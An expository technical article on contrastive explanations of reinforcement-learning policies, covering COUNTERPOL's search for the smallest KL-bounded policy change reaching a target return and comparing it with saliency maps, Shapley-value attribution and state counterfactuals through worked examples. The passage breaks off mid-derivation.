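# Contrastive explanations of reinforcement learning policies: the smallest change that would raise or lower performance

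## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that earn more. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. When the policy is a neural network with thousands of numerical weights, nobody can tell from the weights why the agent performs as well as it does, or why it performs no better. One way to find out is to look for the smallest change to the policy that makes its reward higher or lower by a stated amount, and then study that change.

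In *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, Deshmukh, R. and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to land a simulated lunar craft between two flags, and interrupted the training when it scored 50 on average. They asked for the smallest change to the policy that would raise the average to 100, and the smallest that would lower it to 0. Their algorithm, COUNTERPOL, searches for such a policy by making many small adjustments to the original.

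### States, policies and returns

The lander's state consists of its position, speed and tilt, and whether its legs touch the ground. Its actions are to fire the main engine, fire one of two side engines, or do nothing. Researchers describe this type of task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action), and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the craft got there.

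A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. If a policy always takes the same action in a given state, that action has probability 1. The original policy, π₀, is the one being explained.

One landing, from start to finish, is an episode. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, an episode of three steps with rewards 1, 1 and 10 has a return of 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 10. Chance enters through the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own probabilities, so returns vary from one episode to the next. The performance of a policy is therefore its expected return:

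$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The lander's 50 is an estimate of J, and a single landing may score far above or below it.

"Least change" needs a measure of how far apart two policies are. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For the action probabilities in a single state s it is

$$D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$$

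Suppose in some state the craft can only brake or coast. The original policy brakes with probability 0.9 and coasts with probability 0.1, and a changed policy does each with probability 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. It would be zero only if the two policies had the same probabilities.

KL divergence depends on direction, unlike an ordinary distance. If the even policy were the original and the 0.9/0.1 policy the changed one, the divergence would be 0.511. If the 0.9/0.1 policy is the original and the changed policy never coasts, the formula divides 0.1 by zero and the divergence is infinite. A search that measures divergence from the original policy to the changed one can therefore make an action of the original very rare but cannot remove it. Since a policy has a set of action probabilities for every state, the divergence between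 two whole policies is an average of these figures over states.

### Fact and foil

Philosophers and psychologists have studied questions like "Why 50 and not 100?" for decades. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and reported that people who ask why an event happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, typically what they had expected. The event that happened is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. A contrastive explanation answers the question by citing a difference between the two.

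Which causes count as an answer depends on the foil. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher of science Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year and not in other years. But it may not explain why India had a famine and other countries did not, since they may have had a drought too. The right answer to that question may be the government's failure to store food.

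Under Lipton's difference condition, a good answer must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. For example, Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's syphilis explains this contrast if Jones never had syphilis. If both men had it, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it does not explain why only he developed it.

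For a policy, the fact is its present expected return and the foil is the target return. Lipton admits that his condition works smoothly only where two actual cases exist, as with Smith and Jones, and nobody has a lander that scores 100 and otherwise resembles the one that scores 50. But he also argues that the second case is often a stand-in. Ideally we would compare Smith with himself as he would have been without the disease, and we use Jones because we cannot observe that man. With a policy in a simulator, we can make the ideal comparison, because an engineer can build the altered policy and run it.

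Constructing the foil is also difficult because it requires reasoning backward from effect to cause, asking what would have been different earlier had the outcome been different. Lipton accepts that such reasoning is very indeterminate. If the winner of a race had lost, we couldn't tell which earlier events would have gone differently. Similarly, a great many policies might average 100 on the lander. Requiring the smallest change narrows them down. It also meets Lipton's requirement, quoted by Miller, that fact and foil have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. More than one policy may still remain, since the search may end at any of several equally small changes, as Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out in *BXRL*, a proposal for explaining recurring patterns in what agents do.

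Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that people sometimes just want to know how a fact came about. That dispute hardly matters here, because the asker states the foil as a number. A more relevant worry is whether citing differences is enough. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) restates Lipton's difference condition in description logics, which are formal languages for classes of things and their relations, and finds that the condition alone may not fully explain why the fact holds and the foil does not. It adds two properties meant to capture both what the reasons for fact and foil have in common and how they differ. The same worry applies to policies, since a list of every state in which two neural policies assign different probabilities would technically satisfy the difference condition but could contain millions of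 entries.

### From a classifier's input to an agent's policy

The formal side of the question comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes or give them scores. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that a person refused a loan should learn what would have had to be different to get it. In their example, the applicant earned £30,000 and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. This gives the applicant something to act on or contest without revealing the inside of the model.

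An ideal answer of this type changes as little as possible. For a model f, an actual input x and a desired output y′, Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term measures how far the output is from the desired one, and d measures how far the altered input is from the actual one. In practice, they solve for x′, raise the weight λ, and solve again until the output is close enough to y′. They note a limit of this method when discussing discrimination. If the altered input has a different race from the actual one, the decision depended on race, but the decision may still have depended on race if the altered input leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual shows only some of the things a decision depends on.

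The most literal way to carry this over to reinforcement learning is to let the state be the input and the action the output, and to ask what would have to be different about the state for the agent to act otherwise. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the definition does not transfer directly, since an agent makes its decisions in sequence and an action may depend on goals and plans as well as on the present state. Deshmukh and colleagues make a different substitution. They put the policy in the place of the input:

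$$\pi_{cf} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \big|J(\pi) - R_{target}\big| + k\, D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here R_target is the target return, k sets how heavily distance counts, and the solution π_cf is the counterfactual policy.

| | Explaining a classifier's output | Explaining a policy's performance |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the input x | the policy π |
| What stays fixed | the trained model f | the MDP, with its transitions and rewards |
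| What comes out | a class or score, f(x) | the expected return, J(π) |
| What the asker wants | the output y′ | the target return |
| What should stay small | the distance between inputs | the divergence between policies |

The formulas are similar, but the trained model plays a different role in each. In the loan case it stays fixed while the applicant's circumstances change, whereas in the lander's case the trained model itself changes and the environment is the fixed function that turns it into a result. An applicant can respond to a loan counterfactual by trying to earn more, but only someone who can retrain or edit the agent can act on a counterfactual policy.

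### Four choices

The smallest change that would raise or lower a policy's performance is well defined only once we specify how to measure performance, what target the change should reach, which changes are allowed, and how to measure the size of a change.

Expected return, J, is the usual measure of outcome, but the formula doesn't require it. Rachum and colleagues suggest replacing J with any function that assigns a number to a policy. For a self-driving car, the function could measure tailgating as the average probability of not slowing down when another vehicle is close ahead. The question would then be what is the smallest change to the policy that reduces tailgating to a given level. They analyse this substitution but do not implement it.

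The target is a number on the same scale as the outcome. In the formula above, a policy misses the target if it overshoots or falls short, though for the lander Deshmukh and colleagues accept any policy that comes within 5 points. Asking for "at least 100" will generally give the same answer as asking for exactly 100, because a policy that scores above 100 can usually be moved some way back towards the original and still score at least 100, so it was not the nearest one.

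It is easy to forget to specify what may change. Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but an unrestricted search for one student's nearest counterfactual returned a race of 0.9, which matches neither category, so the researchers had to force the value to 0 or 1. With a policy, the asker might allow new action probabilities in every state or only in some, or might accept only policies that a network of a given shape can represent. If the question is about one recorded episode, the individual actions may change instead.

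In the same law-school data, the choice of distance measure changes the answer. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and a predicted result above the mean, and the task was to find the smallest change that would bring the prediction down to the mean. With plain squared distance, the nearest answer was a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. When the researchers divided each feature's change by how widely that feature varies in the data, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4. Grades span a much narrower range than exam scores, so plain distance had treated an impossible change in grades as a small one. KL divergence avoids this problem because probabilities all share one scale, but choosing it is also a judgement about which changes matter, since it measures changes in action probabilities and ignores whether they send the craft somewhere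 quite new.

### Asking upward and asking downward

Raising the return to a target and lowering it to one require different changes to the policy, and the second is not simply the reverse of the first. For example, a hypothetical lander earns 50 points for braking in time and another 50 for steering towards the pad. Its policy brakes in time with probability 0.9 and steers correctly with probability 0.1, so its expected return is J = 50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1 = 50.

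To reach 70, the two probabilities must add up to 1.4. The pair with that sum and the smallest total KL divergence from the original is about 0.96 for braking and 0.44 for steering, so most of the change falls on steering. To drop to 30, the probabilities must add up to 0.6, and the nearest pair is about 0.56 for braking and 0.04 for steering, so most of the change falls on braking.

The answer to the upward question, why this lander scores 50 and not 70, is that it seldom steers towards the pad, a weakness that a small change would repair. The answer to the downward question, why it scores 50 and not 30, is that it usually brakes in time. A small change would destroy this strength, so the present performance depends on it. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the uses of the two answers in much the same way, as insight into how to improve a policy and what to avoid so as not to spoil it.

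Neither answer is a full list of the policy's strengths or faults. The upward answer gives the nearest improvement, which may be far from the best policy. If the agent's worst fault is a bad overall plan, and fixing it would mean acting differently in almost every state, a minor correction elsewhere may be enough to reach a modest target, and the answer will not reveal the bad plan. The requirement of least change matters even more for the downward question, because ruining a policy is easy. A lander that shuts off its engines at the start will lose many points, but this reveals little about the original policy. The nearest failure is more informative because it keeps most of what the agent already does and spoils only what the target requires. Only the downward question applies to a policy that already earns the highest possible return.

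## How it differs from asking which features mattered

A more common way to explain a trained agent is to ask which parts of its input mattered. For the lunar lander, one could ask how much its tilt contributed to its firing a side engine, or how much of its average score of 50 depends on sensing its speed. Feature attribution methods answer such questions by giving each input feature a score. Rachum and colleagues distinguish an explanation's target, which is what it explains, from its source, which is the information it uses to explain it. Some attribution methods have the same target as a counterfactual policy, expected return, but their source is what the agent observes, while a counterfactual policy's source is a change in what the agent does.

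### Saliency maps

For an agent that receives images as input, a saliency map highlights the regions of an image that affect the agent's choice of action. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) presents such maps for agents that play Atari 2600 video games. The method blurs a small patch of the current frame, so that a ball in that patch becomes a smudge with no definite position. It then compares the policy network's outputs for the blurred and original frames.

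The network first produces one number per action, known as a logit, and a final step turns these numbers into probabilities. If u(I) is the list of logits for frame I, and I′ is the same frame blurred around position (i, j), the saliency of that position is

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| u(I) - u(I') \big\|^2$$

or half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. The method repeats this for every fifth pixel across and down, and colours each region by its result. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a plain grey square, though it would hide the ball too, would add edges and colours to which the network might respond.

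Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked only because the ball and the opponent were fully predictable. They also reported that the maps helped non-experts reason about the agents.

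The saliency formula doesn't include reward, so a region of the screen can be highly salient just because blurring it switches the agent between two equally good actions.

### Testing what people read into the maps

In a set of 90 papers, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019, *Exploratory Not Explanatory*) found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 claims came with further experiments. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver on the screen but mistaken it for an enemy.

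To test claims of this kind, Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game instead of its pixels. Blurring the ball creates an image that the game never produces, whereas moving the ball creates an ordinary frame of a different situation. They trained agents on versions of two games that let an experimenter set the position of every object.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often open a narrow tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel wherever it is. But Atrey and colleagues found that the highlight depended heavily on the tunnel's position. It weakened when they shifted the bricks left and grew stronger when they shifted them right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not preserve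 it either.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The agent may have used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, for example by freezing it or by replacing it with a random number every few steps. All four changed how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to the original pattern. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. This result matters most for explaining performance because the agent's reward changed while the saliency map hardly did, so the map could not have explained the change.

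The enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they came closer to the player. In a third test, the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away and found no reliable effect on saliency for any of the five.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers must then test with experiments. They tested only three types of map, on two games and with one training method, so their results show that plausible readings of a map can be wrong, but not how often. The tests also predate the methods described next, which define more exactly what a feature's score measures.

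### Dividing the return among the features

Later work on attribution relies heavily on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort among the participants. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, so any two parties together have a majority. A party's Shapley value is the difference it makes when it joins a coalition, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. The second party to join always turns a minority into a majority, and each party is second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, regardless of size.

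In reinforcement learning, the participants are the features of the state. Let v(C) be the result when the agent can observe only the features in the set C. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\,v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\,\big]$$

where the average runs over all orders of the features, and C contains those that come before i. This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

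- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the difference between the result with all features and the result with none.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always make the same difference get the same share.
- **Nullity:** a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if the result is a weighted sum of two others, so are the shares.

The axioms do not specify what v should measure. Some researchers had applied Shapley values to an agent's value function, which is its estimate of future return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses tic-tac-toe to show why this approach does not explain performance. A perfect player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so its estimate is the same in every position and every square gets a share of zero. Even the squares holding the two opposing marks that make a block necessary get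 zero, although an agent that could not see those marks might fail to block and lose.

Their own method, SVERL-P, measures the return that the agent would actually earn with less information. For each set C it constructs a marginalised policy:

$$\pi_C(a|s) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s'|s_C)\,\pi(a|s')$$

Here s_C stands for the values of the observed features. The weight p^π(s′|s_C) is the probability that the agent is in state s′, given those values and how often it visits each state. The marginalised policy therefore averages what the original policy would do across the states the agent might be in, and v(C) is its expected return.

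SVERL-P has a local and a global version. In the local version, the agent cannot see the features outside C in one state but acts normally in all others. In the global version, it cannot see them in any state, and averaging the resulting shares over the states it visits gives one number per feature for the whole policy. In a small grid world, the global shares were 1.43 for the agent's horizontal coordinate and 0.64 for its vertical one.

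A feature's share can also be negative. In one state of a taxi simulation, before the agent had picked up its passenger, observing the destination lowered its expected return. With the destination known and the passenger's location hidden, the marginalised policy was more likely to drive towards the destination too early.

Each feature's share of the credit depends on how the method fills in hidden features. Beechey and colleagues (2025) describe a car that follows the arrows on road signs, which also show the distance to its destination. It meets one sign that points right and shows 10 miles, and another that points left and shows 2 miles. The car never uses the distance, but the distance identifies the sign, so the averaging above gives it half the credit for each turn. Drawing the hidden values independently of the visible ones gives the distance no credit, but requires querying the policy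 about signs that don't exist, such as one that points left and shows 10 miles.

### The cost of the calculation

With n features there are 2ⁿ sets C, each with its own marginalised policy and its own return. Eight features make 256 sets, and 36 make almost 69 billion. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which avoids this enumeration by training neural networks. To explain returns, one network estimates how the policy would act with any given features hidden, another estimates the resulting return, and a third estimates the Shapley values for any state directly. FastSVERL estimates the local version, in which the agent loses information only in the state being explained.

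Beechey and Şimşek checked the method on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where the exact values can be computed. All three networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01, although errors in the earlier networks made the later ones less accurate. On versions with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training still settled after roughly a million updates per network. The exact values could not be computed for these larger versions, so the runs show that training is feasible but not that its results are accurate. These runs also explained the agent's actions, not its return. Beechey and Şimşek leave tests with human users to future work.

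### An agent that watches the wrong coin

Even an exact attribution can miss what a counterfactual policy shows. For example, an environment tosses two fair coins, x and y, independently before each episode. The agent sees both and makes a single call of heads or tails, which ends the episode. It earns 1 if the call matches y and 0 otherwise. The trained agent has learned to follow the wrong coin, calling what x shows with probability 0.9 and the opposite with probability 0.1.

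The coins agree half the time. The agent is correct with probability 0.9 when they agree and 0.1 when they differ, so its expected return is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, no better than guessing.

We can first attribute the policy's actions to the two coins. If x shows heads, revealing it raises the probability that the marginalised policy calls heads from 0.5 to 0.9, whether or not y is visible. Revealing y never changes this probability, so x gets a share of 0.4 and y gets zero.

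SVERL-P needs the expected return for each set of visible coins:

| Visible coins | Return when the coins agree | Return when they differ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| y only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

When the coins agree, x gets a share of 0.4, and when they differ, it gets −0.4. In both cases, y gets zero. The global version averages these shares over all tosses, so both features get zero. The local shares are more informative because they show that x misleads the agent half of the time, but they don't show that y would be a better guide.

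Now ask for the nearest policy with a return of 0.6. Let p be the probability of a correct call when the coins differ, and q the probability when they agree. In the original policy, p is 0.1 and q is 0.9. Heads and tails play the same role, so the nearest policy treats them alike and these two numbers describe it fully. Its return is (p + q)/2, so p + q must equal 1.2. The quantity to minimise is the average KL divergence from the original policy:

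$$D = \tfrac12\Big[0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{p} + 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{1-p}\Big] + \tfrac12\Big[0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{q} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{1-q}\Big]$$

At the minimum, taking a little probability from p and adding it to q, or the reverse, must not reduce D. The two halves of the formula must therefore be rising at the same rate. Differentiating each half gives the condition

$$\frac{p-0.1}{p(1-p)} = \frac{q-0.9}{q(1-q)}$$

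Substituting q = 1.2 − p into this equation and solving numerically gives p ≈ 0.256 and q ≈ 0.944, where both sides are about 0.82. The average divergence is then about 0.046. Raising p alone to 0.3 would also bring the return to 0.6, but the divergence would be 0.058. Raising both probabilities by 0.1 would make q equal to 1 and the divergence infinite.

When coin x shows heads, the original policy calls heads with probability 0.9, whatever coin y shows. The new policy calls heads with probability 0.944 if y also shows heads, and 0.744 if y shows tails. It still follows x about 84% of the time, but its call now also depends on y. The original policy scores 0.5 rather than 0.6 because it ignores y.

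Attribution gives y no credit because it measures what each feature contributes to the current policy, which in this example does not use y. The search for a counterfactual policy also considers the rewards for different actions, so it can find value in information that the agent has but does not use. The two methods can also be used together. When applied to the new policy, global SVERL-P gives y all of the extra 0.1 and x nothing.

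### Changing the state instead of the policy

The direct counterpart of the loan example is the smallest change to the state that would make the agent act differently, with the policy unchanged. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pacman in which the agent turns left, although the shortest way to a pill in the top right corner is to the right. The agent may be avoiding a ghost or may have failed to recognise the shortest path. An altered image without the ghost, in which the agent goes right, suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

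To produce such images, Huber and colleagues run the trained agent and sort the frames by the action it chooses in each. They then train one network to convert a frame from one action's group to another's, much as image-editing networks turn a horse into a zebra. A second network checks whether the result looks like a real frame and belongs to the desired group. Training also requires that converting the frame back restores the original, which discourages changes unrelated to the action. The method does not guarantee the smallest possible change, but a user study found that the images helped people understand the strategies of different Pacman agents.

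*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds the smallest change exactly in simpler environments. It describes a state as a list of variables, and each step changes a number by one or replaces one category with another. The algorithm searches outward from the actual state, one step at a time, and checks which action the policy takes in each new state. The first states where the action differs are the nearest ones.

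In the taxi simulation, a trained agent was about to pick up its passenger. Changing the destination did not change its action, but moving the taxi by one cell or the passenger to another location did. The method requires variables that a person can interpret and a policy that always takes the same action in a given state.

A version of the coin agent that always follows x would satisfy both requirements. Turning over x is the smallest change that flips its call, and turning over y has no effect. The explanation would be the same if the environment rewarded matching x, because Elashkin and Grumberg's search does not use rewards.

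### Which method suits which question

When an agent makes a strange move, a saliency map may suggest where to look for the reason, and a changed state gives a concrete case in which the agent would have acted otherwise. A counterfactual policy shows more directly what the agent should do differently to score 100 instead of 50.

Attribution has advantages for someone who wants to know what the present performance depends on. It needs no target return, and it gives one number per feature, with axioms that define what the numbers mean. A counterfactual explanation gives a whole policy instead. For the coin agent that policy is two probabilities, but for the lander it is another neural network, and someone still has to work out which of its many differences from the original matter, for instance by dividing the change in return among the states.

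Beechey and colleagues suggest using global shares to decide which parts of a self-driving car's surroundings are most worth improving. This works for features that the policy already uses well. Using low shares to decide what to discard is riskier. An engineer who removed every sensor with a global share of zero would remove both of the coin agent's sensors, including y, and no policy could earn more than 0.5 without y.

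## Finding the smallest policy change that reaches a target return

A few lines of algebra were enough to find the nearest policy with a higher return for the coin agent, because two probabilities describe its whole policy and a simple formula gives its return. The lunar lander's policy is a neural network, and its return depends on the simulator's physics as well as the network's weights, so there is no such formula to solve. An engineer can only run the policy, measure its return, and change the weights a little at a time.

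Let θ stand for all the weights of the network and π_θ for the policy they produce. COUNTERPOL looks for the weights that minimise the objective given earlier:

$$\big|J(\pi_\theta) - R_{target}\big| + k\, D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

With k = 10, a policy one unit of divergence further from the original must come 10 points closer to the target return to score equally well.

### How heavily distance counts

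The effect of k is easiest to see in a case small enough to solve by hand. Suppose there is one state and two actions, which pay 1 and 0. The original policy takes each with probability 0.5, and the target return is 0.8. If p is the new probability of the paying action, the return is also p, and the divergence from the original is −½ ln(4p(1−p)). As p increases, this divergence grows at the rate

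$$\frac{p-0.5}{p(1-p)}$$

Below the target, raising p by a small amount narrows the gap by the same amount. The change is worthwhile as long as k times the rate above is less than 1. At p = 0.8 the rate is 0.3/0.16 = 1.875, so the minimum lies at the target only if k is at most 1/1.875, or about 0.53. With k = 1, the two terms balance when p − 0.5 = p(1−p), or p² = 0.5, so the search stops at p ≈ 0.707.

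| k | Return at the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 10 | 0.525 |

Below the threshold, the exact value of k makes no difference, because the absolute gap shrinks at the same rate however close the policy is to the target. The squared gap that Wachter and colleagues used for loan decisions flattens out near the target, so any positive k leaves the search short of the target, and their method has to keep raising the weight on the gap. With a squared gap and k = 0.1, the minimum in this example would be at about 0.738.

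When the minimum lies exactly on the target, it is the nearest policy there, because all policies on the target have a gap of zero and are ranked only by distance. But the threshold for k depends on the problem. It is about 1.22 for the coin agent with a target of 0.6, and nobody knows it in advance for a neural policy.

Deshmukh and colleagues found that in practice the KL term keeps the policy too close to the original to reach the target. They mention tuning k for each target as one remedy, but they instead move the KL pivot, the policy from which the algorithm measures distance. The algorithm starts with the original policy as the pivot and replaces it with the current policy after every m updates.

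In the two-action example with k = 1, the search stalls at 0.707. Moving the pivot there resets the divergence to zero. The divergence's rate of growth at 0.8 is then (0.8 − 0.707)/0.16 ≈ 0.58. This is less than 1, so the search reaches the target. With k = 10, the pivot would have to move 14 times.

### Estimating which way to go

To reduce the objective, the algorithm needs its gradient, which is the list of rates at which the objective changes with each weight. For the first term this is

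$$\nabla_\theta \big|J(\pi_\theta) - R_{target}\big| = \operatorname{sgn}\big(J(\pi_\theta) - R_{target}\big)\,\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)$$

where sgn is +1 if the policy scores above the target and −1 if it scores below. The algorithm always steps against the gradient of the objective. If the lander scores 50 and the target is 100, the sign is −1, the two minuses cancel, and the step raises the return as in ordinary training. If the target is 0, the sign is +1 and the same step lowers the return. The upward and downward searches differ only in this sign.

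The gradient of J comes from a standard result known as the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\,Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\big]$$

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The factor ∇ ln π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. The formula therefore scales each action's direction by its expected return.

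Neither J nor Q is known exactly, so COUNTERPOL estimates both from N rollouts of the current policy. It estimates J as the average return of the rollouts. For the Q of an action taken at a given step, it uses the return the agent collected from that step to the end of the episode. If the lander fired its main engine at step 40 and earned 30 points from then on, the estimate of Q for that action in that state is 30.

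Small batches make these estimates noisy. Suppose the two-action policy has a single weight, the log-odds of the rewarded action, which is ln(p/(1−p)). At p = 0.5, each episode in which the agent takes the rewarded action contributes 0.5 to the gradient, and the others contribute nothing. In a batch of 10 episodes, the estimate is 0.25, the correct value, if the agent takes the rewarded action in 5 of them, but 0.35 if it does so in 7.

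Deshmukh and colleagues estimate the return's gradient by dividing a sum by the total number of steps in all the episodes rather than the number of episodes. Ignoring discounting, this gives the gradient of J divided by the average episode length. The KL term does not shrink in the same way, because the objective already defines it as an average over steps. In episodes of 200 steps, a k of 10 in the algorithm therefore balances the two terms as a k of 2,000 would in the objective. As a result, the search is more likely to stall before the target, and the pivot is more likely to have to move.

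### Estimating how far the policy has moved

The KL term compares the pivot with the current policy in the states that the current policy visits. If the N episodes contain T₁, T₂, …, T_N steps, the estimate is

$$D_{KL}(\pi_{pivot}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \approx \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} D_{KL}\big(\pi_{pivot}(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t)\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}$$

where the inner sum runs over the states of episode i. The same rollouts thus serve for both terms of the objective.

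Minimising this divergence trains the policy to imitate the pivot. Apart from a constant, the divergence in one state equals −Σ π_pivot(a|s) ln π_θ(a|s), the loss engineers use to train one network to copy another's choices. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a paper on training language models, splits an objective of this type into a reinforcement learning term and a copying term. COUNTERPOL's updates likewise combine a change in return with a correction towards what the pivot would have done.

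Just after the pivot moves, it is identical to the current policy, so the KL divergence between them is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The first update after each move therefore depends only on the return. If the pivot moved after every update, the KL term would have no effect.

### The algorithm in steps

The inputs are the original policy, the target return, the coefficient k, the number of updates m between moves of the pivot, the number of episodes N per update, a step size, and a tolerance δ.

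1. Copy the original policy. The copy will change, and the original serves as the first pivot.
2. Run the copy for N episodes and average their returns.
3. If the average is less than δ from the target, stop and return the copy as the counterfactual policy.
4. Estimate the gradient of J from these episodes, and give it a plus sign if the average is above the target or a minus sign if it is below.
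5. Estimate the gradient of the divergence from the pivot in the states of the same episodes, multiply it by k, and add it to the result of step 4.
6. Move the copy's weights a small distance against this sum.
7. If the copy has had m updates since the pivot last changed, make the current copy the new pivot. Go back to step 2.

Deshmukh and colleagues applied the algorithm to five simulated control tasks with these settings:

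| Task | k | δ | m | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | 1 | 2.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Pendulum (swing up and hold a pendulum) | 100,000 | 37.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Lunar lander | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Bipedal walker (walk on two legs) | 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

Rachum and colleagues set δ according to the typical size of returns in each task. k varies much more. Returns in Pendulum are only a few times larger than in CartPole, but its k is 10,000 times larger, so reward scale cannot be the only reason k varies. They list the need to tune k for each domain as one of the method's limitations.

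The stopping rule has two side effects. The first is that the search tends to stop before the true return reaches the target, because it checks only a small batch of episodes at every update. In the two-action example with N = 10 and δ = 0.05, the search stops as soon as exactly 8 of 10 episodes yield a reward. A policy with a true return of 0.7 passes this check 23% of the time, and the original policy, with a true return of 0.5, passes it about 4% of the time. Running the final policy for many more episodes would reveal the shortfall.

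The other side effect is that COUNTERPOL may not find the policy nearest the original, because it stops at the first policy inside the tolerance band. Many policies may earn the target return, and a search that continued could move among them towards the nearest one. In theory, a very small k guarantees that the minimum is the nearest policy on the target, but in practice the search can stop before reaching that minimum. With so little weight on distance, the search is guided almost entirely by the return until it enters the band.

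The procedure also uses many episodes, because each update needs a new batch. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest reusing episodes from the original policy so that fewer new ones are needed. Rachum and colleagues propose replacing return with a measure of behaviour, which would avoid rollouts altogether because their measures depend only on the policy's action probabilities for a fixed set of observations.

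### The price of moving the pivot

Rachum and colleagues say the pivot lets the policy "walk" away from the original in controlled increments. Each increment is short, but the walk need not end at the nearest policy with the target return. The coin agent shows why, using figures calculated by hand from exact probabilities, not measured in an experiment.

The nearest policy with a return of 0.6, calculated earlier, raises the probability of a correct call from 0.1 to p ≈ 0.256 when the coins differ and from 0.9 to q ≈ 0.944 when they agree. Its average divergence is about 0.046. A search with a fixed pivot finds this policy if k is below 1.22 and the search runs until it reaches the objective's minimum.

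Now suppose that k is very large, that the search finds the minimum for each pivot, and that the pivot then moves there. Each stage changes the policy very little. For a pivot with probability p, the new probability p′ satisfies

$$\frac{p'-p}{p'(1-p')} = \frac{1}{k}$$

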